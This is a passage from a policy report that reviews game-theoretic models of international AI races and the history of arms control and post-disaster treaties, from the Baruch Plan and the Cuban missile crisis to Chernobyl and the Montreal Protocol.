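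Tan's result seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues' finding that a large enough C makes states stop, but each result follows from its assumptions, and the two models address different questions. Roussel and colleagues ask, among other things, whether a state would break a pause that its rival was keeping. In that case the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal, because the joint pause carries no risk. Tan asks what a state should do when it expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't, and leaves out the possibility that both hold back.

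The models also differ on whether a state can reduce the risk of catastrophe by pausing alone. In Tan's model it cannot. In the model of Roussel and colleagues it can, because the state that pauses might still win, and its system would then be safe. For equal rivals with σ at 0.1, the risk is about 12 percent if one races and 15 percent if both do. This gap of 3 percentage points keeps C from canceling out, but it is so small that C has to reach 8.9 before a state will pause alone.

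Zero seems too low to me. In Tan's model, a system becomes safer the longer its developer works on it, and competition shortens that time, so a state that dropped out might give its rival more time to be careful. Tan compares leading and following at a fixed moment of deployment, which excludes this effect. But the rival might use the extra time to advance further rather than to make its system safer, and a government could reasonably doubt that its restraint would make much difference.

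Tan's argument is therefore strongest late in a race, when the rival is about to deploy and nothing will change its mind. It doesn't show that a joint pause would collapse. In the middle row of the table, a state that fears catastrophe will race if its rival races but will keep a joint pause once C exceeds 1.8, so the difficulty is getting both states from racing to a joint pause.

### What rivals know about each other

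A model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that inspections could make a race more dangerous by showing each state how far the other has got. The model has two teams at full enmity whose abilities differ by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions. If neither team knows its own ability or the other's, the risk of disaster is zero. It rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own ability, and to 42 percent if each also knows the other's, because a team that discovers its rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

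*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this warning holds only for some races. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues allow the weaker state to win by luck. They call a race more "decisive" when a small lead brings a large advantage. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because giving up a little safety can change who wins.

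Information has two effects in the model. If rivals learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful. If they learn that they are close, both cut their precautions. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In the plotted case, which assumes strong enmity, openness is safer than secrecy below a decisiveness of about 6 and riskier above it. At that threshold, a lead equal to a tenth of a state's maximum precautions gives it about a 65 percent chance of winning.

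The paper illustrates both dangers with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, against 40 American ones. Sputnik is the paper's example of the opposite problem. The Soviet launch in October 1957 was public, the two countries were close in the race, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite about four months later.

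These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, one for each combination of gap and information. They also admit that decisiveness is hard to measure. It was presumably low in the early stages of AI research, when nobody knew which methods would work. It would be much higher if the remaining steps depended mostly on computing power. In that case, news that a rival was only weeks behind could do serious harm.

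The order in which states reveal their progress and accept limits may therefore matter. Two states that compare capabilities while still free to race could frighten each other into going faster. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, avoids this by having both countries suspend training while they declare their chips. Tan expects inspections to calm a race while both states are far from AGI, since each can see that it has time. Near the end of the race, inspections could show the laggard that it is about to lose and prompt it to deploy an unsafe system.

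Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's system can cause a disaster. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its own care protects it less. If neither state knows its ability, enmity is total and both states' precautions count equally towards overall safety, each chooses half the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered. The exception is a state that would have chosen complete safety anyway. This is another reason to be cautious about the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which the race ends as soon as someone wins. They acknowledge that a loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence.

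### Sharing technology in return for restraint

If states race mainly because the loser gets nothing, one remedy is to share the prize. Tan calculates the share the follower would need for the competing states to be no hastier than if they decided together. In the earlier example, with a 15 percent risk and a deployment cost of 0.1, the winner would have to hand over 45 percent if a disaster meant a loss of 3 for each state. Tan also suggests requiring a developer to post a large deposit before deployment and forfeit it for deploying an uncertified system. The ideal deposit would be twice each state's loss from the disaster, an amount Tan concedes nobody could pay.

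A promise to share the prize is hard to rely on because the winner has to keep it after it no longer needs the loser's cooperation. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, offers a possible answer. It starts from the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power.

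In one model, two states, a leader and a laggard, accumulate knowledge about AI over many rounds. Research brings immediate benefits, sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states, and may at any point produce a "transformative AI" that wins the race. The states can strike a bargain in which the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

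Stafford and Trager explain why paying a laggard not to race might fail. A laggard that received one large payment could take it and resume the race. A laggard that received regular payments would fall further behind until it was no longer a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to be credible, so the leader has a continuing reason to share. They find that this bargain can hold even if either side's monitoring is imperfect.

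A bargain in which the leader shares instead of racing works only if the lead is the right size. In one example, where losing the race is very damaging, the bargain holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to try to catch up. If the leader is three or more ahead, it prefers to race. When everyday AI advances are less valuable, a large lead can also prevent a race, because the laggard gives up or accepts whatever the leader offers.

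Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the benefits only once the United States had a clear lead. Stafford and Trager's model suggests making the offer earlier, while China can still threaten to catch up.

This bargain is seriously limited as a way to prevent catastrophe, because the leader continues its research and is certain to reach transformative AI before the laggard. In the model, accidents come only from earlier technologies, and the winner collects its prize when the transformative system arrives. A deal could remove one racer and some of the pressure to hurry, but it would do nothing to stop the leader from losing control of what it built. The laggard would also have to accept permanent second place in return for older technology, which a proud government may find hard to justify to its public.

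### The value of waiting

Waiting is valuable when a decision is hard to reverse and more information is coming. Economists compare waiting to holding an option. A company that delays building a factory can still build it next year, but it can't get its money back if it builds the wrong one.

A second example, also made up for this report, applies this to AI. Suppose a state has no rivals. A system it could build now has an 85 percent chance of being safe, which is worth 1, and a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worth −C. If the state waits a year, research will reveal whether the system is safe, but the delay will reduce the value of a safe system by a tenth. Building now is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Waiting is worth 0.85 × 0.9, or 0.765, because the state will cancel the project if the system turns out to be dangerous. Waiting is better once C exceeds about 0.6.

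Irreversibility makes C large, so a modest delay is a small sacrifice for a chance to avoid permanent failure. If the state could switch off a failed system and try again, failure would do little harm and the state would have little reason to delay. The delay also has to produce useful information, because if the year's research revealed nothing, the state would face the same gamble for a smaller prize.

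A rival reduces the value of waiting. If the rival builds a system with the same 15 percent risk while the first state waits, the first state loses the race and still runs the risk. If the chance of this is 50 percent, waiting is better only when C exceeds about 6.2. At 90 percent, C has to exceed about 52. If the rival is certain to build, no value of C is large enough, which is Tan's cancellation again. An enforceable agreement restores the value of waiting by making the rival less likely to build. If it cut the chance from 90 to 10 percent, a C of about 1.2 would be enough.

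Waiting can still be worthwhile for competitors, even without an agreement. Tan cites work by the economist Helen Weeds on research races between companies, where enough uncertainty about the technology can lead both to hold back before they eventually race. But those companies can lose no more than they invested, and one that waits is safe from its rival's mistakes, whereas a state that waits would still suffer from a catastrophe its rival caused.

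The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that repeatedly choose whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. The most dangerous state is often a laggard that is bitterly hostile to the leader and not too far behind, because it can win only by cutting corners on safety. If this laggard catches up, the shared risk falls. Less hostile or less capable laggards tend to wait, and when the leader faces one of these, a closer race is more dangerous.

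Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. If researchers make a powerful version of the technology somewhat safer, states may deploy it instead of a weaker but safer version. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the total risk. The possibility of backfire weakens the argument that governments can fund alignment research and do without limits, at least while alignment methods are only moderately reliable.

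Unlike the state in the example, people who advise waiting often want governments to wait for evidence before signing an agreement while companies continue to build. Governments then remain free not to sign, but a dangerous system may be built before they decide. A state that signs can usually withdraw later, though it may have fallen behind by then. Irreversibility therefore favours an early agreement most clearly when withdrawal is easy and catching up is possible. If a state could never catch up, the effects of restraint would be irreversible too.

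### The limits of these models

None of these models provides a way to estimate C or the probability of a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see losing control as increasingly harmful, and point to open letters, opinion polls and safety summits since 2023. These show growing concern, but not whether any head of government considers a catastrophe twice or ten times as bad as winning is good. In the joint pause example, that difference determines whether a government that sees a 5 percent risk will cheat.

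The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose C is 3 for both, but one puts the risk from racing at 15 percent and the other at 5 percent. The first will keep a joint pause, but the second will break it. Averaging the two estimates would be misleading, because an agreement needs both states to prefer it. Roussel and colleagues treat the severity of a catastrophe as known and the same for both states, and leave differing beliefs for later work.

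Several results also depend on which choices a model leaves out. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries will certainly develop AGI, so they can compare faster and slower development but not a halt. Roussel and colleagues allow only a complete pause or a race, although they suspect that continuing with more precautions might sometimes be better than either. They also treat each country as a single person. A president who faces an election within four years might reject a pause whose benefits would take ten years to appear, and a company might oppose a pause that would benefit its country.

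Most of the models include only a single decision, whereas real states would watch each other for years. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives conditions under which the threat of future retaliation can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. That threat helps only while states can still retaliate later. Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. States might have several chances to stop if danger builds up gradually, but only one if it arrives all at once.

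A model can show that a joint pause is stable without showing how two racing states would reach it. In the Trust scenario, a race is just as stable, so each state will pause only if it has reason to expect the other to pause at the same time. That reason could come from a treaty, a frightening accident or a conversation between two leaders who believe each other, and the mathematics is equally consistent with all three.

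## Agreements that followed a disaster, a near miss or a costly race

If a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, something has to move two states from racing to pausing. Leicht thinks it will be a crisis, and Wilkinson and colleagues write that international regimes have "rarely emerged from foresight alone". Many treaties followed disasters or near misses, but those events did not necessarily cause them.

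A shock caused an agreement if the states would otherwise have agreed to much less, or to nothing. It only sped up the agreement if they were already moving towards roughly the same terms. Neither can be tested directly, but it helps to ask whether someone had offered the same terms earlier, why the other side refused, and what else had changed by the time it accepted. If shocks cause agreements, governments are unlikely to limit AI until something goes badly wrong. But if shocks mostly speed up agreements, years of slow work beforehand matter more, and something milder than a disaster might be enough to complete one.

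### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later by the United States gave governments a vivid demonstration of the atomic bomb's danger. The new United Nations set up a commission on controlling atomic energy in January 1946, but it was deadlocked by the end of that year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces what happened in between.

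A group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up the most detailed American plan and had given it to the State Department by March 1946. Under this plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be helpless if the scheme collapsed. The financier Bernard Baruch revised the plan and presented it to the commission on 14 June. He told the delegates that they were there "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005, a short history for the Carnegie Endowment).

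Baruch's version was harder on the Soviet Union. It barred countries from using their veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment, and it began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. Each state would punish its own offenders. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

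Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, because it faced so many obstacles. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep theirs to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and they weren't much afraid of an arms race because they expected to stay ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, that comparing Soviet industry with American was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have looked to Moscow like a threat to its existence. In an essay for Asterisk, Carl Robichaud quotes Gromyko's later recollection that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, because he understood that Truman would not give up American ones.

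A demonstration of a weapon's danger does not always produce restraint. Officials in Washington and Moscow knew what the atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they concluded that it was an effective weapon. The Soviet Union sped up its bomb project and Britain restarted its own. Together, the United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

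Hiroshima made officials willing to discuss things they would normally have dismissed. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments considered nothing so radical for any other weapon in the 1940s, and that the United States, then the only country with the bomb, adopted international control as official policy. On their account, though, the US government had lost whatever hope it had in the plan by mid-1946, and both sides went on negotiating for propaganda. An op-ed in the Financial Times, *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, takes a kinder view of the American offer, calling it "unprecedented and noble". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics of the analogy say AI lacks the international consensus that followed Hiroshima. People did widely agree that the bomb was terrible, but the American and Soviet governments never agreed on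 who should give up what, or in which order.

### The hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages arrived hours late. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which one to believe.

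The first agreement after the Cuban missile crisis dealt with this problem. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), the United States proposed a direct line between the two leaders on 12 December 1962. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed on 20 June, and the teletype machines started work on 30 August. Miller adds that someone had raised the idea as early as 1958, without success. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls it "no coincidence" that the agreement came so soon after the crisis.

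The two sides had been getting closer before the Cuban missile crisis, however. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, records that the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, and that the Soviet Union proposed better communications in July. Both had put the idea into drafts for general disarmament, which had little chance of success. After the crisis, the United States offered it separately. The crisis therefore seems to have determined the timing, and to have persuaded both governments to accept a small agreement without waiting for a large one.

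The hotline agreement required each government to keep its own end working and to deliver messages promptly. Neither gave up any weapons or promised to use the line well. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the leaders exchanged twenty messages while they tried to arrange a ceasefire, and in one the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty was more demanding, and it followed years of failure, which Kimball and Boese (2003) describe in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1958 and stalled over inspections, which the United States demanded and the Soviet Union regarded as spying. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested banning only tests in the atmosphere, because countries could detect those without inspections. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed such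 tests, refused. In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text in ten days. ADST (2016), which collects the oral histories of American diplomats, attributes their speed to almost a decade of earlier deliberation. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August.

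The Soviet government rejected very similar terms 13 months before the missile crisis and accepted them nine months after it. This is the best evidence among the arms cases that a near miss caused an agreement, though other things had changed too.

The Atomic Heritage Foundation gives two explanations for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, public anger about radioactive fallout and the Cuban missile crisis. It cites a textbook that calls the treaty "a direct response" to concern about environmental damage, and quotes the nuclear chemist Glenn Seaborg, who thought the crisis had made Kennedy more devoted to arms control than any other president he had known. Anger about fallout had not been enough on its own, since the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962 despite protests.

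Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the test ban treaty also helped settle a dispute about whether West Germany would get its own bomb, which Moscow dreaded. A country that couldn't test in the atmosphere would find it much harder to develop one. In return, the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone under an unwritten understanding between the two sides. Cameron also thinks Khrushchev changed course because his defeat in Cuba had convinced him that confrontation no longer worked, which is a different motive from horror at nuclear war. If the failure of confrontation was the decisive motive, a frightening AI incident might not be enough to stop a race, because leaders would also have to conclude that racing wasn't getting them what they wanted.

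The treaty was legally binding, but it had no inspections and allowed underground tests. To win the support of his military chiefs, Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Underground testing continued for three more decades. Once the fallout had diminished, public pressure for a complete ban weakened, and states didn't finish negotiating one until 1996.

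### The disputed link to later nuclear treaties

Some accounts of the Cold War trace the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the SALT I strategic arms agreements of 1972 back to the Cuban missile crisis, by way of the hotline and the test ban. In his history, Cameron gives more weight to the events in between.

Robichaud notes that in March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. China's nuclear test in October 1964 made that forecast more believable. The CIA had described the country as "near the margin of bare subsistence", so if China could build a bomb, many other governments could too. In the second half of 1966, signs that India was moving towards a weapon persuaded the superpowers to compromise over West Germany's role in NATO's nuclear planning, a dispute that had been holding up the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The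 treaty was therefore mostly a response to the forecast that nuclear weapons would spread.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also required little of the United States and the Soviet Union, the two governments that wanted it most. The nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, so the two superpowers were limiting other countries much more than each other. France and China stayed out for decades, and India, Israel and Pakistan refused to join.

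Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence and credits later shocks with strengthening it. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries drew up a list of equipment that they would sell only under international safeguards. After inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi programme in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote stricter inspection rules, which states could accept or decline. In both cases governments were adding to an arrangement that most of them already supported, which is easier than persuading two rivals to create one.

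SALT did limit the superpowers' own forces. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two missile defence sites, and a separate five-year agreement froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,056 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The deal came almost ten years after the Cuban missile crisis. Cameron attributes it to a Soviet build-up that had nearly closed the gap, a Soviet wish to turn that strength into prestige, and an American revolt against military spending during the Vietnam War. In August 1969 President Nixon's missile defence programme passed the Senate by one vote. He privately doubted SALT, but he couldn't rely on Congress to pay for a longer arms race. He then pushed ahead with weapons that the agreement didn't cover, including missiles with several warheads each.

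The missile crisis may also have contributed to SALT by prompting a Soviet arms build-up. *The Decade of Détente*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says that the Soviet Union had about 300 deliverable nuclear weapons in 1962, against 5,100 for the United States, and that its leaders were determined not to be humiliated again. Their build-up eventually produced the rough equality on which SALT rested. If this is right, the crisis led to both a test ban within a year and a faster Soviet arms programme for the rest of the decade.

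### The Washington Naval Treaty

SALT came about partly because the arms race was expensive, and Leicht thinks expense played an even bigger part in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The historian David Kaiser writes in Time that the United States had decided in principle to build 48 battleships, one for each state. At a conference in Washington in 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes astonished the other naval powers by proposing that they all cut their building plans drastically. They agreed to much smaller navies, with American, British and Japanese battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3. In theory, this left none of the three able to risk a naval war against another.

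Kaiser stresses the First World War, which had persuaded many people that another such war might end civilisation, and doesn't mention cost. But that war was a shock to armies even more than to navies, and the European powers didn't begin negotiating general disarmament until 1932. Hitler walked out of those talks the following year. The war alone can't easily explain why limits on battleships came ten years earlier and succeeded for a time. Battleships were extremely expensive and hard to hide, so governments had a strong reason to want fewer of them and a good chance of noticing if a rival built more.

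The Washington treaty's limits were precise, but they lasted only as long as the parties wanted them. In 1936 Japan refused to be bound any longer, and the major powers began building larger battleships. Later treaties had a similar weakness. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares the Washington treaty with others, including the NPT, the ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None sets conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse, and most of their provisions on ending cover withdrawal by a single state. The United States, for example, announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001.

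The naval case is encouraging in that the powers didn't need a disaster at sea to learn that the race wasn't worth its cost. It may be a poor guide to AI, however, because battleships earned no revenue and data centres can. Governments are unlikely to tire of the cost of an AI race while private investors are willing to pay most of it.

### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. About 140,000 people left the area, although very little radiation escaped. American regulators tightened their rules, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own reactors, and in 1982 the IAEA began offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them. No treaty followed, because the accident exposed faults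 that the United States could correct by itself.

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government tried to conceal the accident and admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, states negotiated two binding conventions through the IAEA. One requires a government to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and the other provides for assistance after one.

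Here the shock does look like a cause. Seven years after Three Mile Island, states still had no general duty to warn their neighbours, and Wilkinson and colleagues say that Cold War tensions had blocked binding conventions until then. Agreement came quickly because the IAEA already had lawyers who could draft a treaty and experts whom both blocs trusted, and the Soviet Union was a member. If governments had needed to build such a body first, they would probably have taken years.

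The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but led only to a non-binding action plan. The conventions on notification and assistance already existed. A new treaty would probably have had to set rules for how governments run their reactors, a much greater demand than requiring them to warn one another.

An accident that leads to no treaty can still produce safety practices that others adopt after a later accident. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute through which they inspected one another's plants. After Chernobyl, operators from around the world formed an association that copied this system.

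### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), commonly used as refrigerants, were destroying the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

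Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. The treaty began with limited cuts that governments could later strengthen, and it used trade sanctions to discourage states from staying out.

The ozone hole made the danger visible, but before anyone saw it, the UN's environment programme had built a forum for negotiations. The American chemical company DuPont had also developed substitutes that it could sell at a profit, which turned it from a powerful opponent of regulation into a supporter. Inside the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, Secretary of State George Shultz accepted the science and pressed for a strong treaty. The hole seems to have determined when governments signed and perhaps made the treaty more ambitious. But whether a strong treaty was possible at all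 seems to have depended on commercial interests, because without the substitutes governments might have gone on arguing even after seeing the hole.

*Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) points out that action on climate change remains difficult even though scientists largely agree about it. Oil companies have had less reason than DuPont to change sides. AI developers are more like the oil companies, since none has a safe product that would earn more once governments had banned the dangerous one.

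### Banks, ransomware and a pandemic

The financial crisis of 2007–08 destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset value and hit all the major economies at once. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, and how regulators agreed on tougher rules, known as Basel III, for how much capital banks must hold. Basel III depends on each country's regulators to apply it. Poorer countries that had suffered from the crisis had little say in designing the rules.

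In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority to act.

COVID-19 did far more harm than any of these events. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of the true toll start at about 19 million. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, states revised their existing health regulations in 2005, but the Ebola outbreak of 2014 led to no binding agreement. In December 2021 governments agreed to negotiate a treaty on pandemics, and they adopted one in 2025. Nobody has the power to enforce it directly, the United States is not a party, and the negotiators left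 disputes about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens for later. Chernobyl caused a tiny fraction of the deaths but led to binding conventions in five months, so the size of a disaster is evidently a poor guide to the strength of the agreement that follows.

### Five conditions

A comparison of the nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggests that a shock is more likely to lead to an international agreement under five conditions:

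- **Existing institutions.** A body with technical experts and diplomatic standing can bring governments together and draft a text quickly.
- **Clear attribution.** Governments know what caused the harm.
- **Cross-border harm.** The damage reaches several countries, so that none can treat it as somebody else's problem.
- **Aligned politics.** The governments that matter want an agreement more than they want an advantage over one another.
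- **Ready solutions.** Someone has already worked out a response that governments could adopt.

The table applies these conditions to the cases they came from, then to Hiroshima and Cuba. The judgements in the last two rows are this report's own.

| Shock | Institution | Attribution | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Domestic only | No treaty |
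| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong treaty |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Weak treaty |
| Hiroshima | New | Yes | Threatened | No | Drafted | No treaty |
| Cuba | Yes | Yes | Threatened | Yes, afterwards | Yes | Hotline and test ban |

Only aligned politics matches the result in every row. The attempt at control after Hiroshima failed despite meeting nearly every other condition, including a detailed plan and a commission whose only job was to consider it. Aligned politics is also the hardest condition to check in advance. Often the main evidence that two governments' interests had aligned is that they signed an agreement, in which case the condition restates the outcome. The ozone case avoids this problem because DuPont publicly changed its position before the treaty existed.

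The other four conditions probably affect how fast and how well governments act once they want to. But the sample is very small, and people chose the cases because they were famous.

If governments disagreed about the cause of an AI disaster, they might be slow to act together. The United States and China were arguing about where COVID-19 came from while other governments were trying to organise a common response.

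### Accident treaties and limits on power

The Chernobyl conventions required very little of the states that signed them, and none had to close a reactor. A government that reports an accident promptly doesn't become weaker than its neighbours, and it wants warnings even from neighbours it dislikes. The hotline was similar in that neither superpower could gain much by secretly neglecting its own end, so neither had to inspect the other's.

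Treaties that limit a rival's power are harder to get. Each side worries about what the other will have when the treaty ends, and a state that cheats successfully may gain a lasting advantage. The Baruch Plan faced this difficulty, and the horror of Hiroshima did not remove it. The Washington treaty and SALT partly overcame it, but both came out of long and expensive competition. The Montreal Protocol falls between the two kinds, because it imposed real costs on industry but no country's security depended on CFCs.

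This distinction affects what an AI incident could achieve. A serious accident might quickly lead to a duty to report AI failures, or to a direct line between the officials responsible for them, and both would be worth having. But a ceiling on training like the one in the MIRI draft treaty would limit power, and among these cases only the test ban shows rivals accepting such a limit within a year of a near miss. They already had the terms, each could detect the forbidden tests without entering the other's territory, and both could keep testing underground. Supporters of a ceiling on AI also have draft terms. But no state can yet detect a forbidden training run from a distance as reliably as it could detect an atmospheric nuclear explosion, and an exemption as generous as underground testing would defeat the ceiling's purpose.

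## Attempts to limit weapons in advance

Governments have also considered limits on several weapons before anyone had used them, and sometimes before anyone had built them. They rejected or failed to agree on early limits for the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and missiles with several warheads. They did agree to keep some weapons out of Antarctica and orbit and off the seabed, and to ban lasers designed to blind. Rivals can therefore agree on limits without a shock first, but most of these agreements covered weapons that the great powers did not much want.

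### The atomic bomb

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned in Britain how far the American and British bomb project had got. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes parts of a memorandum he wrote for President Roosevelt in July 1944. He wanted the two governments to approach their allies, including the Soviet Union, before the bomb was ready. Any temporary advantage, he wrote, "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He expected other countries to catch up, because the work kept revealing easier ways to make the explosive material.

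Bohr wanted scientists everywhere to share their discoveries and every major industrial or military plant to be open to international supervision. In the first talks, however, each government would say only what it would do if an atomic weapon proved possible. Physicists who knew one another from before the war could make the first contacts. Bohr warned that if the Allies waited until the project was far advanced, the same offer might look like coercion.

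CERN Courier reports that Roosevelt listened to Bohr sympathetically and Winston Churchill rejected the idea angrily. The two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in September 1944 and recorded in a short note that the suggestion of telling the world about the project, with a view to an international agreement, "is not accepted". The text in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) also calls for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Churchill later sent a copy of the note to Washington with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

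Roosevelt showed the note to none of his advisers, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. Less than two weeks later, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, urged Secretary of War Henry Stimson to consider international control. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that they hoped the prospect of a far larger hydrogen bomb would persuade Stimson. Roosevelt and Stimson instead kept the project secret and preserved the diplomatic leverage it might give them.

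Stalin might well have refused to open every Soviet factory to inspectors, but nobody asked him during the war. Secrecy also achieved less than Roosevelt and Churchill had hoped. It kept diplomats from discussing the bomb, but Stalin learned about it from spies inside the project. The United States made its first offer in the Baruch Plan of 1946, after it had used two bombs, and Moscow saw the terms much as Bohr had feared.

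Franck, Hughes and five other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made a later attempt in *The Franck Report* (1945). They predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States first revealed the bomb, and thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

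The 1945 Franck Report proposed demonstrating the atomic bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then offer to give up the bomb if other countries accepted supervision. The report warned that using it on Japan without warning would destroy the trust an agreement needed. Even if a race was unavoidable, it argued, the United States should delay it and leave other countries unsure whether such a bomb would work.

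Stimson's advisers on atomic policy, the Interim Committee, had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Four physicists advising the committee then reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The committee had also heard James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, argue for staying ahead in all nuclear weapons while trying to improve relations with Russia. According to the minutes that Galison and Bernstein quote, those present generally agreed with him.

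Franck and colleagues believed that only a lack of trust, "and not lack of desire for agreement", stood in the way of a deal. They were describing what game theory calls a trust dilemma between the United States and the Soviet Union. Byrnes wanted an American lead whatever the Soviet Union did, a preference closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

### The first hydrogen bomb test

President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, over the objections of the government's main scientific advisers on atomic weapons. In the spring of 1952, with the first full test due that autumn, Secretary of State Dean Acheson set up a disarmament panel chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. Its members included Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. The panel surprised Acheson by trying to stop the test.

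The panel wanted a mutual ban on testing hydrogen bombs. It argued that nobody could develop one without a test, and that each side could detect the other's tests from a distance, so neither would have to admit inspectors. The United States had a large enough lead in ordinary atomic bombs to risk such a ban. A successful American test would prove to Soviet scientists that a hydrogen bomb was possible and give them a reason to hurry.

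Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, gave Acheson three arguments against it:

- The Soviet Union would use the ban to catch up and then break it.
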